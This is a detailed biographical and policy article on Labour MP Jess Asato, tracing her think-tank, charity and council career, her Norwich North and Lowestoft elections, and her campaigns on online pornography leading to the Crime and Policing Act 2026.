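# Jess Asato: from charity public affairs to Labour MP for Lowestoft

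## Labour politics and think tanks, to 2015

Jess Asato is a British Labour politician who has been the MP for Lowestoft, on England's east coast, since July 2024. She is best known for her campaigns on online harms, first pornography and then sexual images made with AI. In June 2026 she sued Elon Musk's company xAI, saying that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make fake sexualised pictures of her.

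Before entering Parliament, Asato worked in public affairs for two charities, SafeLives and Barnardo's. Public affairs is the work of influencing laws and government policy on behalf of an organisation, by writing briefings, meeting ministers and officials, and drafting amendments for sympathetic MPs to put forward. In the Commons she is a backbencher, an MP who is neither a minister nor an opposition spokesperson. Backbenchers have no department or policy budget, so they have to persuade people who do, which is similar to public affairs work.

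Asato grew up in and near Great Yarmouth, a few miles up the coast from Lowestoft, and studied law at Trinity Hall, Cambridge. She told Dejevsky (2015), in the *Independent* profile *General Election 2015*, that her essays there tended to drift from what the law said to what she thought it should say. She traced her interest in politics to the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the car ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people, and to the safety failures that the inquiry found. "You can criticise the regulations, but they keep people alive," she said, and she later made much the same argument for regulating websites.

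### Young Fabians, the Social Market Foundation and Progress

Asato came into the Labour Party through the Young Fabians, the youth wing of the Fabian Society, a think tank affiliated to Labour. According to *Fifteen for 2015*, the Society's profiles of new candidates, a Young Fabian conference on Europe in 1998 first made her feel she had a part to play. The following year she helped Camden Labour Party with the European elections by keeping the leaflet printer running all day. She chaired the Young Fabians in 2003/04, according to the Society, though some lists have the year before.

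Accounts also differ on her later post in the parent Fabian Society, and some call her its vice-chair. Her byline in the Society's own magazine, Fabian Review (2013), reads "chair of the Fabian Society", which should settle the question for autumn 2013. The usual dates for her term are 2012 to 2014. The confusion may come from her time as vice-chair of the Electoral Reform Society, a separate body.

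Her first policy job was as a health researcher at the Social Market Foundation, a think tank whose board she joined in 2025. In 2004 she edited a collection there on whether drug companies and others should communicate directly with patients. She was also one of five listed contributors to an October 2007 report on co-payment, in which users of a public service pay part of its cost, as with prescription charges or university tuition fees. The other contributors were academics and an economist from the Institute for Fiscal Studies.

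*Charging Ahead?*, by Smith, Bailey and colleagues, starts by observing that every country charges for some public services, and that Britain charges for fewer because of the welfare settlement of the 1940s. It assumes that an uncertain economy and possible deficits might force ministers to reconsider charges. It examines the case for new or higher charges in health, higher education and local government, particularly whether they would be fair to poorer users. The foundation's summary presents this as a debate about whether a case exists, so calling it a demand that patients pay would overstate it.

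The think tank also had a view on funding. In *Sharing the burden*, Rossiter argued for co-payments. She pointed out that Gordon Brown's last Budget allowed total public spending to grow by only about 2% a year in real terms between 2008 and 2011, and she saw no good reason to lower the official estimates of what the NHS would need. If both the Budget and the estimates were right, something had to fill the gap. Asato's early training was in questions like this, about who pays for a service and who provides it, which are far removed from online safety.

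In 2007, the year Gordon Brown succeeded Tony Blair as prime minister, she moved to Progress. The pressure group dated from the early days of New Labour, the party's turn to the centre in the 1990s. Its mission, she recalls in Progress' *Jess Asato*, was to get Blair and Brown into government. By 2009 she was acting director, and that September the *Daily Telegraph* ranked her 78th in a list of the hundred most influential people on the British left.

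Alongside her work at Progress, Asato campaigned to change how Britain elects its MPs. Under the existing system, the candidate with the most votes in each constituency wins, even with only a third of the vote. From 2009 she was a director of Vote for a Change, which called for a referendum on the system. For the May 2011 referendum, she ran Labour Yes!, the campaign by Labour supporters of the alternative vote, in which voters rank candidates in order of preference. Voters rejected the change by roughly two to one. She remained vice-chair of the Electoral Reform Society until 2015.

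### The "preferred provider" dispute

As acting director of Progress, Asato challenged the Labour health secretary, Andy Burnham. The tax-funded National Health Service (NHS) does not deliver all of its own care, and under Blair it bought a growing share from private companies and charities. On 17 September 2009 Burnham announced that the NHS would become the "preferred provider" of its services. The Health Foundation's *NHS as the preferred provider policy* quotes his complaint that the unintended message of earlier reforms to the wards had been "Public bad. Private good". A hostile commentator in HSJ, a trade magazine for health managers, wrote that in practice existing NHS providers would take precedence over alternatives, and a failing service would get two chances to improve.

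In a letter to Burnham dated 20 November 2009, preserved by Progress's successor, Progressive Britain (2009), Asato praised Labour's record and then made three objections. First, Labour's 2005 manifesto had promised to consider voluntary organisations "on equal terms", and she credited some of the NHS's improvement to that openness. Second, confining outside providers to entirely new services would waste their ideas just as money was getting tight. Third, charities already delivered £4.7 billion of NHS services, and many had planned on continued public contracts. If Burnham wanted staff to feel valued, she suggested, he could do it through pay, training and careers.

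Most of the seven people who signed with her came from the voluntary sector. They included Simon Blake of Brook, a sexual health charity for young people where Asato was a trustee, and Peter Kyle, then at a charity leaders' association, who in 2024 became the cabinet minister responsible for the Online Safety Act. Julian Le Grand and Paul Corrigan, who had both advised Blair on health, also signed.

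The trade union Unite replied on Progress's website within days, arguing that a health service split among organisations competing for contracts would stop cooperating over patients (Progressive Britain, 2009). Unite, which also represented charity workers, said that short-term funding, high staff turnover and falling pay made charities a poor base for health care. A reader commenting under the original letter objected that the signatories said they *believed* outside providers had improved the NHS but offered no proof. The objection was fair, since the letter gives figures for the growth of the voluntary sector but none for what happened to patients.

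Burnham's policy did not last. The commentator in HSJ soon said it was in its "death throes", after a put-down from the prime minister and the Department of Health's decision to halt an investigation by the NHS's competition panel. The commentator read that decision as an admission that the policy could not survive legal scrutiny. On that account, opposition from Downing Street and the policy's legal weakness ended it, and Asato's letter may have made little difference.

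The letter resurfaced five years later, in November 2014, when the Commons debated a bill from the Labour MP Clive Efford to repeal parts of the Health and Social Care Act 2012, which the Conservative–Liberal Democrat coalition had passed. Emma Lewell MP's *Emma votes to protect NHS from privatisation* (2014) describes those parts as having "opened up the NHS to competition". Asato, by then Labour's candidate in Norwich North, backed the bill, and her opponents called her a hypocrite. The *Eastern Daily Press* headline on 21 November included both the charge of "hypocrisy" and Labour's reply, "privatisation to a ludicrous extreme".

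Her answer was that the coalition had gone far beyond anything Labour did. Efford made the same argument in the Commons that day, when an MP challenged him over Labour's own use of private providers. According to Hansard (2014), the official record of debates, he conceded that Labour had "unlocked the door to competition", but said it had done so in a modest and measured way that bore no comparison with the "raw market mechanisms" of the 2012 Act.

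That defence is partly right, since someone can want the NHS to consider charities fairly and still oppose a law that pushes competition through the whole service. But the 2009 letter supported private firms as well as charities, and it set no limit on how far competition should go. It objected to a minister giving NHS bodies priority for NHS work. A Norwich voter who read the letter and then heard Asato on privatisation in 2014 had some reason to think she had changed her mind, or at least her emphasis.

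### Islington and the "professional politician" charge

Asato won a seat on Islington council, in north London, in May 2010 and represented St George's ward for just under three years. Her main post was chair of the Corporate Parenting Board. A council is the "corporate parent" of every child in its care, which means its councillors and staff share a duty to look after the child's home, schooling and health as a good parent would. The board checks whether they fulfil this duty. This was Asato's first formal responsibility for vulnerable children, years before she worked for a children's charity.

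She also took up poverty in the ward. She told residents of the Hilldrop Estate that a new "poll tax" could leave some of them "absolutely destitute", according to Islington Now, a local news site. She was probably referring to the cut in help with council tax that took effect in April 2013. The original poll tax was the flat-rate local charge that helped to end Margaret Thatcher's premiership.

She also worked two days a week in Westminster as political adviser to Tessa Jowell, the former culture secretary and Olympics minister. In 2012 Labour members in Norwich North, about a hundred miles from her ward, chose her as their parliamentary candidate.

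In November 2012 the *Islington Tribune* reported complaints from her Islington rivals that she had gone missing from St George's and was spending too much time in Norfolk. They also called her a "professional politician", a common British insult for someone who has gone from university to think tank to Parliament without working outside politics. Fellow councillors defended her attendance record. She resigned her seat in February 2013 to concentrate on Norwich.

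Her colleagues' defence dealt only with the meetings, the part of the charge that anyone could check. The critics had a point about her paid work, since a think tank, a pressure group and an ex-minister's office are all political. Her unpaid work was more varied. Labour's candidate biography, reproduced in *Jessica Asato*, lists years as a governor of a special school, the trusteeship at Brook, mentoring young people from disadvantaged areas, and a Norwich charity that taught excluded pupils.

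### Norwich North, 2012 to 2015

Norwich North had been Labour until 2009, when its MP, Ian Gibson, resigned over the parliamentary expenses scandal and the Conservative Chloe Smith won the by-election. Smith held the seat in 2010 by 3,901 votes. Asato opened her campaign in September 2012 by asking readers of the website LabourList for a pound for each vote of that majority. In *Help me beat Chloe Smith*, Asato (2012) argued that Labour had a good case locally and that the difficulty was getting it to residents.

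The seat was 67th on Labour's list of targets, the one that would give the party a Commons majority if it gained the same swing everywhere. Asato described her method to the Fabian Society as "localising the national". She linked the coalition's NHS reorganisation to pressure on the local emergency department, and linked the national argument over living costs to people in Norwich working two jobs.

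Childcare was the policy she argued for at most length. Her piece for the Fabian Review proposed state-funded care for all children aged one to five and claimed that it would pay for itself. She relied mainly on a figure from the think tank IPPR, which put the state's gain in tax, after childcare costs, at £20,050 over four years for each woman who returned to full-time work after a year's maternity leave. She added that mothers were giving up jobs because childcare used up their wages. She also cited a large study of pre-school education in which children who had attended good nurseries did better at language, reading and numeracy, whatever their family background.

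The £20,050 is the return on one mother who goes back to work full-time, so it supports the case less than Asato suggested. A universal scheme would also pay for the children of parents who were already working, and those parents would bring in little new tax. Whether the scheme saved money overall would depend on how many mothers took jobs because of it, and the article does not give that number. The evidence on children is stronger, but it supports good nurseries in particular, so a universal scheme would have to maintain quality. Asato was open about the electoral motive too. Childcare costs had risen fastest in the East and South East of England, where Labour had to win seats. She raised childcare at the 2014 party conference, with figures showing 1,000 fewer places in the East.

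The shop-workers' union Usdaw helped to sponsor Asato's campaign, and Lord Oakeshott, a former Liberal Democrat, gave £10,000. In the last weeks, a constituency poll by Lord Ashcroft put her one point ahead of Smith. When Dejevsky spent a day with her that April, Asato said that government was "about moral leadership" and more than better management.

She lost by ten points. These are the official figures for 7 May 2015 from UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Norwich North on 7 May 2015*:

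| Candidate | Party | Votes | Share | Change since 2010 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe Smith | Conservative | 19,052 | 43.7% | +3.1 |
| Jess Asato | Labour | 14,589 | 33.5% | +2.0 |
| Glenn Tingle | UKIP | 5,986 | 13.7% | +9.3 |
| Adrian Holmes | Green | 1,939 | 4.4% | +1.5 |
| James Wright | Liberal Democrat | 1,894 | 4.3% | −13.9 |
| Mick Hardy | Independent | 132 | 0.3% | – |

Polls overstated Labour's support across Britain that year, so the eleven-point miss was not peculiar to Norwich. The Liberal Democrat result in the table is more informative. An essay in the same issue of the Fabian Review as Asato's childcare piece had set out a route to a Labour majority that relied largely on people who had voted Liberal Democrat in 2010. In Norwich North the Liberal Democrats lost nearly 14 points, and Labour gained two. Vote shares are not evidence of who moved where, but UKIP, the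 anti-EU party, gained more than four times as much as Labour, and Smith's majority grew to 4,463.

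## Charity public affairs and the Lowestoft election, 2015 to 2024

After losing in Norwich, Asato worked for charities for about nine years. She went first to SafeLives, a UK-wide domestic abuse charity, where she became Head of Public Affairs and Policy, and then to the children's charity Barnardo's as Head of Policy and Public Affairs. *Here are 10 (more) new Labour MPs to keep an eye on*, a guide to the 2024 intake by the lobbying firm College Green Group, lists nearly six years at SafeLives and three at Barnardo's. Asato told the Commons in March 2025 that she had worked for a domestic abuse charity for six years (Beyond the Vote, *Speeches by Asato*). On either account, she changed jobs in about 2021.

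### SafeLives and the Domestic Abuse Act

The Domestic Abuse Act 2021 took four years to become law. Theresa May announced a bill in early 2017, and MPs began work on it in July 2019, but it fell because of that year's general election. Ministers introduced a new version in 2020. While that version was waiting to go to the House of Lords, Asato wrote an article, *Safe Lives*, in which she compared the campaigners to the soldiers in "The Grand Old Duke of York", who climb a hill only to come straight down.

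The bill already contained much that SafeLives wanted. It gave public bodies a single legal definition of domestic abuse, which for the first time covered economic abuse, such as controlling a partner's money or transport. It set up a Domestic Abuse Commissioner and barred abusers from cross-examining their victims in person in the family and civil courts. It created a protection order that could require an abuser to attend a behaviour change programme, and made breaching it a crime.

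The charities' largest gain came during the Commons stages, when the government agreed that the law should treat children who live with domestic abuse as victims in their own right, not merely as witnesses. In her article, Asato credited "intensive advocacy by the women's and children's sectors". She also cited SafeLives research on children who had lived with abuse, in which 52% had behavioural problems and 60% felt responsible for what had happened. When she later stood for Parliament, the Lowestoft Journal reported that she had worked in the coalition behind the change. This claim is modest and credible, though there is no way to separate her part from that of the other campaigners. In her 2024 candidate statement, she also said she had helped convince ministers to introduce Ask for ANI, a code word that victims can use to get help.

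SafeLives failed to get what it wanted on services. The bill required councils to support victims in safe accommodation, which mostly means refuges, but most victims never go to one. SafeLives' *Domestic Abuse Bill doesn't go far enough* put the number supported in refuges at 12,000, against about 65,000 adult victims and 85,000 children supported in the community. The charity expected councils short of money to cut community services, which were optional, to fund the required support in refuges. Asato added that the government had set aside £90 million for the new duty, about half of what the charity Women's Aid thought it would cost.

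She also objected that a law funding only refuges implied the victim would be the one to leave, when campaigners had spent years trying to change the question from why a woman doesn't leave to why a man doesn't stop. She backed an amendment, drafted by her next employer, Barnardo's, that would have made councils provide enough services for the whole family, including the abuser.

The government offered a consultation on community services instead. Asato signed SafeLives' reply, *Response to Government commitment to consultation*, which told supporters that their voices were "leading to change". The charity Action for Children pointed out that the Act required councils in England to support children living in refuges but not the majority, who lived at home. In its *Response to Domestic Abuse Bill gaining Royal Assent*, SafeLives welcomed new multi-year funding for the advisers who support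 victims, but warned that many survivors would still go without help.

In her article, Asato had also asked for better protection for migrant victims, a duty on public sector staff to ask about abuse and act on the answer, and more programmes for abusers. SafeLives' *Domestic Abuse Act* includes none of these in its list of gains, which consists of the recognition of coercive control, the court protections and the new status of children.

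### Barnardo's and the Online Safety Bill

At Barnardo's, Asato campaigned for new rights for young carers in the Health and Care Bill, but she came to focus mainly on pornography. The Digital Economy Act 2017 had provided for age verification to keep children off pornography sites, but in October 2019 the government decided not to bring that part into force. Campaigners put their hopes in the next bill, which became the Online Safety Act 2023.

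The Act requires online services to deal with illegal content and protect children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The draft published in 2021 covered social media and other sites where users post material, but not commercial sites that published their own pornography.

In December 2021 Barnardo's (2021) led a coalition of charities, including SafeLives, in asking the culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, for compulsory age verification on every site with pornography and powers for Ofcom over the commercial ones. The government then added a new part to the bill, requiring sites that publish pornography to ensure that children are "not normally able" to encounter it. In written evidence to the MPs examining the bill in 2022, Barnardo's said this followed representations from itself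 and others. It worried that the wording would let sites treat the duty as a box-ticking exercise, and asked for minimum standards set by Ofcom and a time limit.

Barnardo's also argued in its evidence that age verification was necessary but not sufficient, and this became its main theme. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) has to approve pornography before anyone can sell it on DVD in the UK. It refuses some material that is not a crime to possess, including scenes that promote an interest in incest or show acts likely to cause serious injury, such as strangulation. Websites could show the same scenes freely. Barnardo's wanted the same rules for DVDs and websites, and commissioned a YouGov poll in which 69% of adults agreed that pornography illegal on DVD should be illegal online.

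The argument from consistency is stronger than some of the figures Barnardo's cited with it. The charity warned that children could access pornography more than 50 million times in three years, a number it reached by multiplying a 2015/16 government figure of 1.4 million times a month by 36. It also surveyed its own frontline staff, of whom 26% had supported a child who had seen pornography and 32% thought it gave children unrealistic expectations of sex. These staff work with children already in difficulty, so their impressions don't show how common the harm is. Barnardo's also cited a North American study in which teenagers who watched violent pornography were six times as likely to be sexually aggressive two years later. That is better evidence, although teenagers inclined to aggression may also be more likely to seek out such material.

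### The meeting of 6 July 2022

The documents cited so far are the charity's, and the contact named on its evidence to MPs was another member of staff, Emma James. Asato's own contribution is clearest in the minutes of a meeting held by the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Social Media (2022), an informal cross-party group of MPs and peers with no power to make law. The group had invited Chris Philp, the minister in charge of the bill, and Asato was one of three speakers from outside Parliament. She was speaking for Barnardo's, and the minutes are a summary rather than a transcript.

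Asato welcomed the age verification duty and asked for it to start quickly, but she thought it inadequate. She said some determined teenagers would get round the checks, while other children came across pornography by accident on Snapchat and Instagram, where accounts posted short clips as advertisements. On sites where users post the content, she said, the bill made age verification only an option, and only where the site expected children to be its main users.

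Asato also wanted the law to regulate what the sites showed as well as who could open them, because age verification would not affect adults. Producers made actors look younger than they were, which in her view normalised sexual interest in children and drove demand for real abuse. She also said that some abused children watched pornography to make sense of what had happened to them, and found films that presented sex within stepfamilies as normal. Barnardo's had drafted amendments with the Centre to End All Sexual Exploitation (CEASE), a campaign group. She added that payment companies could also put pressure on the sites, as PayPal and Mastercard had done when they stopped handling payments for Pornhub.

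The weakest part of this argument is the claim that legal pornography leads people to child abuse images. Asato said only that it was "sometimes a gateway", and Barnardo's relied mainly on the concerns of police and practitioners. People who work with offenders can report that many of them started with mainstream sites, but a very large number of men who used those sites never offended. The case for applying the DVD rules online does not depend on the gateway claim, since Parliament had already accepted those rules for discs. Applying them online would be harder, though, because the BBFC can watch a DVD before it goes on sale, while a large site takes in far more video than any board could view. Someone would have to apply the standard quickly, and after videos had been published.

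Philp replied that the most extreme pornography was already illegal and that the bill would make platforms remove it proactively. He accepted that there was other material the BBFC would not license and said it was "difficult to deal with". He suggested that the Lords might consider listing it among the harms that were legal but that platforms would still have to address. A few months later, the government dropped the "legal but harmful" duties for adults from the bill, which ruled out this option.

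The main objection to age verification came from an assistant to Aaron Bell, the Conservative MP who co-chaired the group. Bell was concerned that checks would push users onto the dark web, a part of the internet that requires special software and where illegal material is easier to find. If he was right, the checks could lead some of the children they were meant to protect to worse material.

Asato replied that Barnardo's had looked into this and found no evidence that it would happen to children. Children under ten mostly saw pornography by accident, she said, so they would not look for it elsewhere. A large share of older children followed the rules, and she thought few users would seek the material out if a site turned them away. She said that even a partial reduction in the numbers would greatly improve many children's lives.

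This is a good answer for young children, because a child who stumbles on a video has no reason to install special software to find another. It is less complete for the determined teenagers she had mentioned a few minutes earlier, and it did not cover adults, who were also among Bell's "users". Barnardo's could not have found much evidence either way in Britain, where the government had abandoned the only previous scheme before it began. Her two positions are still consistent. If checks stop most children but miss a minority, they are worth having, and what the minority can still see matters more.

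At the meeting, Lord Bethell, a Conservative peer who supported age verification, said the technology for estimating a user's age with AI was far from credible. Asato mentioned an article by an anonymous Pornhub moderator and asked how anyone could rely on companies that gave moderators low pay, few breaks and little training. She said the bill did nothing about this.

### Three requests, and what the Act did

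By spring 2023 the bill had reached the Lords. On 21 May Barnardo's (2023) published an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, with dozens of signatories. It made three requests. The bill received Royal Assent and became law on 26 October. The Act met most of one request and left out the other two.

Barnardo's asked that providers establish "beyond reasonable doubt" that no child could open pornography, on social media as well as on dedicated sites. The Online Safety Act requires age checks that are "highly effective", a lower standard, and it covers social media that allow pornography. The charity's chief executive, Lynn Perry, welcomed the age-check duty in *Online Safety Act receives Royal Assent* (2023), on the day the Act became law. Asato had been right to worry about delay. In July 2025 she noted in LabourList that the rules restricting online pornography to over-18s would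 "finally" come into force on the 25th of that month, 21 months after the Act.

The charity also wanted the same content rules online as offline. Its *Online Safety Bill briefing* (2023) backed an amendment from Baroness Benjamin requiring services to exclude anything more extreme than R18, the BBFC's category for explicit films that only licensed sex shops may sell. The Act does not include this rule. It requires services to act against pornography that is already criminal, and most of what the BBFC would refuse on other grounds stayed legal online. The government promised a review of pornography instead.

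Barnardo's third request was for companies to verify that everyone who performs in pornography is an adult and has consented. The Act does not require this. In 2025, as an MP, Asato tabled new clauses that took up both of the requests missing from the Act.

Perry signed the letter for Barnardo's, and Asato's name is not on it. She still worked at the charity that February, when LabourList's *Two more local Labour Parties select their next parliamentary candidates* (2023) described her job in the present tense, and Progress lists it as her post before she entered Parliament. As head of policy she very probably contributed to the letter, but the wording is the charity's. Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act* (2025) records her telling MPs in February 2025 that she was "proud to have worked on the Online Safety Act", which the 2022 minutes support.

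### Lowestoft

Labour members in Waveney, the Suffolk seat that included Lowestoft, chose Asato as their candidate at a hustings on 24 February 2023. Four trade unions backed her: Unison, the GMB, Community and Usdaw, which had also supported her in Norwich. The Conservative Peter Aldous had held Waveney since 2010, and his majority in 2019 was 18,002.

Asato's candidate statement covers her work on domestic abuse, then discusses crumbling infrastructure, green industry and the cost of living. It mentions that one child in four lived in poverty in some Lowestoft wards. She did not campaign on pornography, and the statement does not mention online safety, which was a large part of her job at the time.

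Before the election, a national boundary review replaced Waveney with a new seat called Lowestoft, a name an earlier constituency had used until 1983. UK Parliament's record of the Lowestoft seat shows that all of it came from Waveney. The new seat kept about nine-tenths of Waveney's population and lost the countryside around Bungay, so Aldous was defending largely the same electorate.

Asato won on 4 July 2024 with a majority of 2,016, a figure that UK Parliament's *Jess Asato Elections won* also records. The votes below come from East Suffolk Council's *Declaration of Result of Poll* (2024). The last column compares each vote share with an estimate of the 2019 result on the new boundaries.

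| Candidate | Party | Votes | Share | Change since 2019 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jess Asato | Labour | 14,464 | 34.6% | +6.4 |
| Peter Aldous | Conservative | 12,448 | 29.8% | −31.1 |
| June Mummery | Reform UK | 10,328 | 24.7% | – |
| Toby Hammond | Green | 3,095 | 7.4% | +2.2 |
| Adam Robertson | Liberal Democrat | 1,489 | 3.6% | −1.5 |

Asato won the seat with 125 fewer votes than she had received when she lost in Norwich, and a share only about one percentage point higher. The candidate with the most votes wins, so the share needed depends on how the other votes are divided. Most of those votes had gone to one opponent in Norwich, but in Lowestoft the Conservative vote collapsed and Reform UK, a party to the right of the Conservatives that had not stood there in 2019, took a quarter of the total.

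Labour won about 1,700 more votes in Lowestoft than its estimated 2019 total, while the Conservatives lost about 15,200. Turnout was 56%, so roughly one registered voter in five chose Asato. These figures support a more cautious reading than that of College Green Group, which called her victory symbolic of a Labour "renaissance" in Suffolk, where the party also gained other Conservative seats.

Asato had campaigned in 2011 for the alternative vote, which eliminates the lowest candidates in turn and passes their votes to each voter's next choice. Under that system, if every Green and Liberal Democrat voter had ranked her above Aldous, she would have reached 19,048 votes, still short of half, and Aldous would have needed about 82% of Reform voters to overtake her. He would have needed fewer if she had received fewer of those transfers. She might well have won under the alternative vote too,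 but the result would have depended on the second choices of Reform voters.

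## Parliamentary roles and the pornography amendments, 2024 to 2026

Asato gave her first speech in the Commons on 26 July 2024. She spoke about NHS dentistry and about Tessa Jowell, whom she had advised while serving as an Islington councillor. That October she joined the Education Committee, a cross-party group of backbenchers who question ministers and publish reports on schools and children's services. The government has to respond to the reports but can reject their recommendations. She also sits on the board of the Social Market Foundation, which gives her no parliamentary power.

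On 2 December 2025 the health department appointed Asato as its adviser on violence against women and girls (VAWG), which the government has promised to halve within a decade. Advisers make recommendations to ministers, who make the decisions. To change the law, Asato still had to speak, vote and table amendments like any other MP.

Her charity work influenced her work as an MP. She tabled new clause 8, a proposed addition to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill that would have abolished the defence of "reasonable punishment" in England. That defence lets a parent accused of common assault argue that a smack was acceptable discipline. Scotland and Wales had already abolished it. Her years in the domestic abuse sector also shaped her vote against legalising assisted dying for terminally ill adults. An abuser who controls a partner's money and movements might also push that partner towards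 an early death, and a doctor might not notice.

In April 2026 she asked ministers to change a proposed legal definition of "honour"-based abuse to refer to a "person or persons". Relatives often commit this abuse together, and she feared that overstretched police officers would read the singular literally. She told MPs that she and others had tried and failed to get such a definition into the Domestic Abuse Act 2021 (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*).

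### How a backbencher's clause can become law

MPs can table new clauses at report stage, when a bill returns from committee to the whole House. The Speaker chooses which ones MPs may vote on, and a government with a large majority can defeat any of them. A government backbencher therefore often speaks for a clause without forcing a vote, hoping ministers will promise something similar.

The bill then goes to the Lords, where the government has no majority and peers can pass amendments against its wishes. When the bill comes back, MPs can accept a Lords amendment, reject it or propose their own version, called an amendment in lieu. The two Houses have to agree on a single text before the bill can become law. A backbencher's idea can become law even if nobody votes on the original clause, although ministers usually rewrite it first.

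Asato used this route on pornography by proposing amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill, a very large criminal justice bill. She could draw on the pornography review that ministers had promised alongside the Online Safety Act. Baroness Bertin, a Conservative peer, published the review in February 2025. On 18 June 2025 Asato told the Commons that her new clauses 102 to 105 reflected Bertin's recommendations. She also thanked Barnardo's, CEASE and UK Feminista, a campaign group that runs the all-party parliamentary group on commercial sexual exploitation.

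### The four new clauses

New clause 102 would have banned pornography showing any strangulation. Asato said existing law required sites to remove such material only when the act was clearly life-threatening. If all of it were illegal, the Online Safety Act would require platforms to remove it. She told MPs about Hannah, whose killer, James Morton, had strangled her on the day they met and had often watched pornography of this kind. Barnardo's had cited strangulation as an example of what the film classifiers refused to pass, but none of the charity's three requests in 2023 went as far as a separate criminal offence.

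Asato used new clause 103 to take up the charity's request for the same content rules online as offline. She concentrated on films in which young-looking adults play children, with school uniforms and stuffed toys as props, and on "step-incest" films. She said producers used step-relations to get round the ban on incest material. She thought pornography about a stepfather and stepdaughter should not be legal, whether or not the actor was over 18.

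New clause 104 dealt with a gap in the Online Safety Act. The Act's duties on illegal content covered pornography sites where users could post or interact, but not sites that showed only commercially produced films. Those sites already had to check visitors' ages, and Asato wanted the illegal content duties to cover them too.

New clause 105 would have required sites to verify that every performer was an adult and had consented, which was the charity's third request. Asato added a right for performers to withdraw their consent later. She described the case of Kate, whom traffickers had taken from Britain into the American industry, and argued that viewers cannot know whether a woman on screen agreed to be there. This argument is stronger than those about pornography's effects on its audience, because a film of someone who did not consent is a record of abuse whether or not it influences anyone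 who watches it.

### From the Commons speech to the Act

On 19 June, the day after the debate, the government announced that it intended to ban strangulation in pornography, as Dazed's *The government's ban on choking pornography is a publicity stunt* reported. Asato's speech is unlikely to have caused the announcement, since departments don't usually prepare one overnight. Her earlier talks with ministers may have helped, and in the debate she thanked the justice minister Alex Davies-Jones for her engagement on the clauses. But Bertin had recommended a ban months before.

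In November 2025 another justice minister, Baroness Levitt, put the government's own amendment to the Lords. It set maximum sentences of two years in prison for possession and five for publication, according to Reason (2025), an American libertarian magazine. Asato continued to campaign on the other clauses. Westminster Brief's *Pornography and Violence against Women* (2025) records that on 10 December she presented a petition from Lowestoft constituents asking the government to extend the offline safeguards to online pornography.

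Bertin took up the remaining proposals in the Lords, and peers passed amendments on step-incest, adults playing children and checks for performers. The government replied on 14 April 2026. Introducing the government's own changes, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, said that Asato had "rightly raised concerns" about strangulation, and pointed to the amendments that made it an offence (Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026)). She then offered narrower versions of Bertin's amendments.

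Jones accepted a ban on pornography depicting step-incest only where one of the characters is under 18, because she wanted to cover cases in which the act portrayed would itself be illegal. A film about a stepfather and his adult stepdaughter therefore stayed legal, although Asato had objected to such films in June. Asato welcomed the change as a ban on content that "features step-incest", which made it sound wider than it was. Jones also accepted an offence covering pornography in which adults credibly play children, and promised a delivery plan for the rest of the gap between online and offline rules.

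The Lords had passed a full scheme for performers. Under their amendment, the regulator could have fined a site that failed to make the checks, up to the same limits as in the Online Safety Act, as UK Feminista's *Ten terrible arguments against safeguards on pornography websites* explains. Jones said she agreed with the principle but that departments had to work out the most effective method. The amendment in lieu requires the government to report to Parliament within 12 months of the Act and lets it make regulations. Asato told MPs that the regulations would let performers withdraw consent retroactively. Jones mentioned only age and consent to sharing, so whether performers get the right to withdraw will depend on what the regulations contain.

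New clause 104 appears to have been dropped. The pornography measures that Jones described included no equivalent, and Asato did not raise it in her speech that day. A commercial site that publishes a banned film can still be prosecuted, but Ofcom's illegal-content duties are easier to use against a company abroad because Ofcom can act without a trial. Without something like clause 104, those duties do not cover sites that host only commercial films.

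The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), and the pornography offences came into force in England and Wales on 6 November.

| New clause | Proposal | Had Barnardo's asked for it? | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | Ban all strangulation pornography | Only as part of its case for offline rules | Law, extended to suffocation |
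| 103 | Same content rules online as offline | Yes | Partly law: offences on incest and on adults playing children, with a plan promised for the rest |
| 104 | Illegal-content duties for every pornography site | In part: it wanted Ofcom to have powers over commercial sites | Apparently dropped |
| 105 | Checks on performers' age and consent, with a right to withdraw | Yes, except for the right to withdraw | A power to make regulations, and a report due by April 2027 |

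The Ministry of Justice's guidance *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), published in October, sets out what the offences cover. An image must be pornographic, explicit and realistic. Possession carries up to two years in prison for images of strangulation, suffocation or incest, and up to three for images where someone is, or pretends to be, under 16. Publication carries up to five years in every case, and sending an image to one other person can count as publication.

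People have a defence if they had no reason to suspect what an image showed, if they received it without asking for it and did not keep it for long, or if they had a legitimate reason to have it. People who took part in the act may also have a defence if they meet further conditions. Anyone who already owned a banned image had to delete it before 6 November.

### The evidence for the strangulation ban

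Asato argued for the offence in April 2026, saying that 36% of women under 34 had been strangled during sex and that strangulation was now the second most common cause of stroke in young women. She did not name a study for either claim.

The first is close to a figure from the Institute for Addressing Strangulation. The radio group Rayo's *Porn crackdown to address 'epidemic of violence' against women and girls* describes the institute's survey of more than 2,300 people, in which about 35% of adults of both sexes reported being strangled or choked at least once during consensual sex. If this was Asato's source, either she applied a finding about all adults to young women, or the radio report left out an age limit.

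The survey counted people who had experienced this once, during sex they had agreed to, while "have been strangled" suggests an assault. Some of them will have wanted it and others won't, and the total does not separate the two. The survey is reasonable evidence that the practice is common, but it can't show how much of it pornography caused.

The stroke claim is weaker. Pressure on the neck can tear the lining of an artery, and a clot can then form at the tear and block blood to the brain. Tears in the neck arteries are among the leading causes of stroke in younger adults, but they also follow car accidents, sports injuries and sudden neck movements, and many have no obvious cause. Their high ranking therefore doesn't show that strangulation is a leading cause. To support Asato's claim, a study would have to count the strokes that strangulation caused and compare them with every other cause.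 Without such a study, the claim should be limited to saying that strangulation can cause a stroke.

Some of her other figures have similar problems. In 2025 she told MPs that CEASE had found 30 million videos with a Google search for choking pornography, but a search engine's count is a rough estimate of matching results and includes many duplicates. In April 2026 she cited research in which 43% to 63% of people who had committed offences involving child abuse images began by habitually watching "barely legal" films. Like the gateway argument Barnardo's had used, this leaves out the viewers who never offended. She also said that a step-parent or family member commits half of all child sexual abuse, but that figure combines two groups, so it can't show how much of the abuse involves step-parents.

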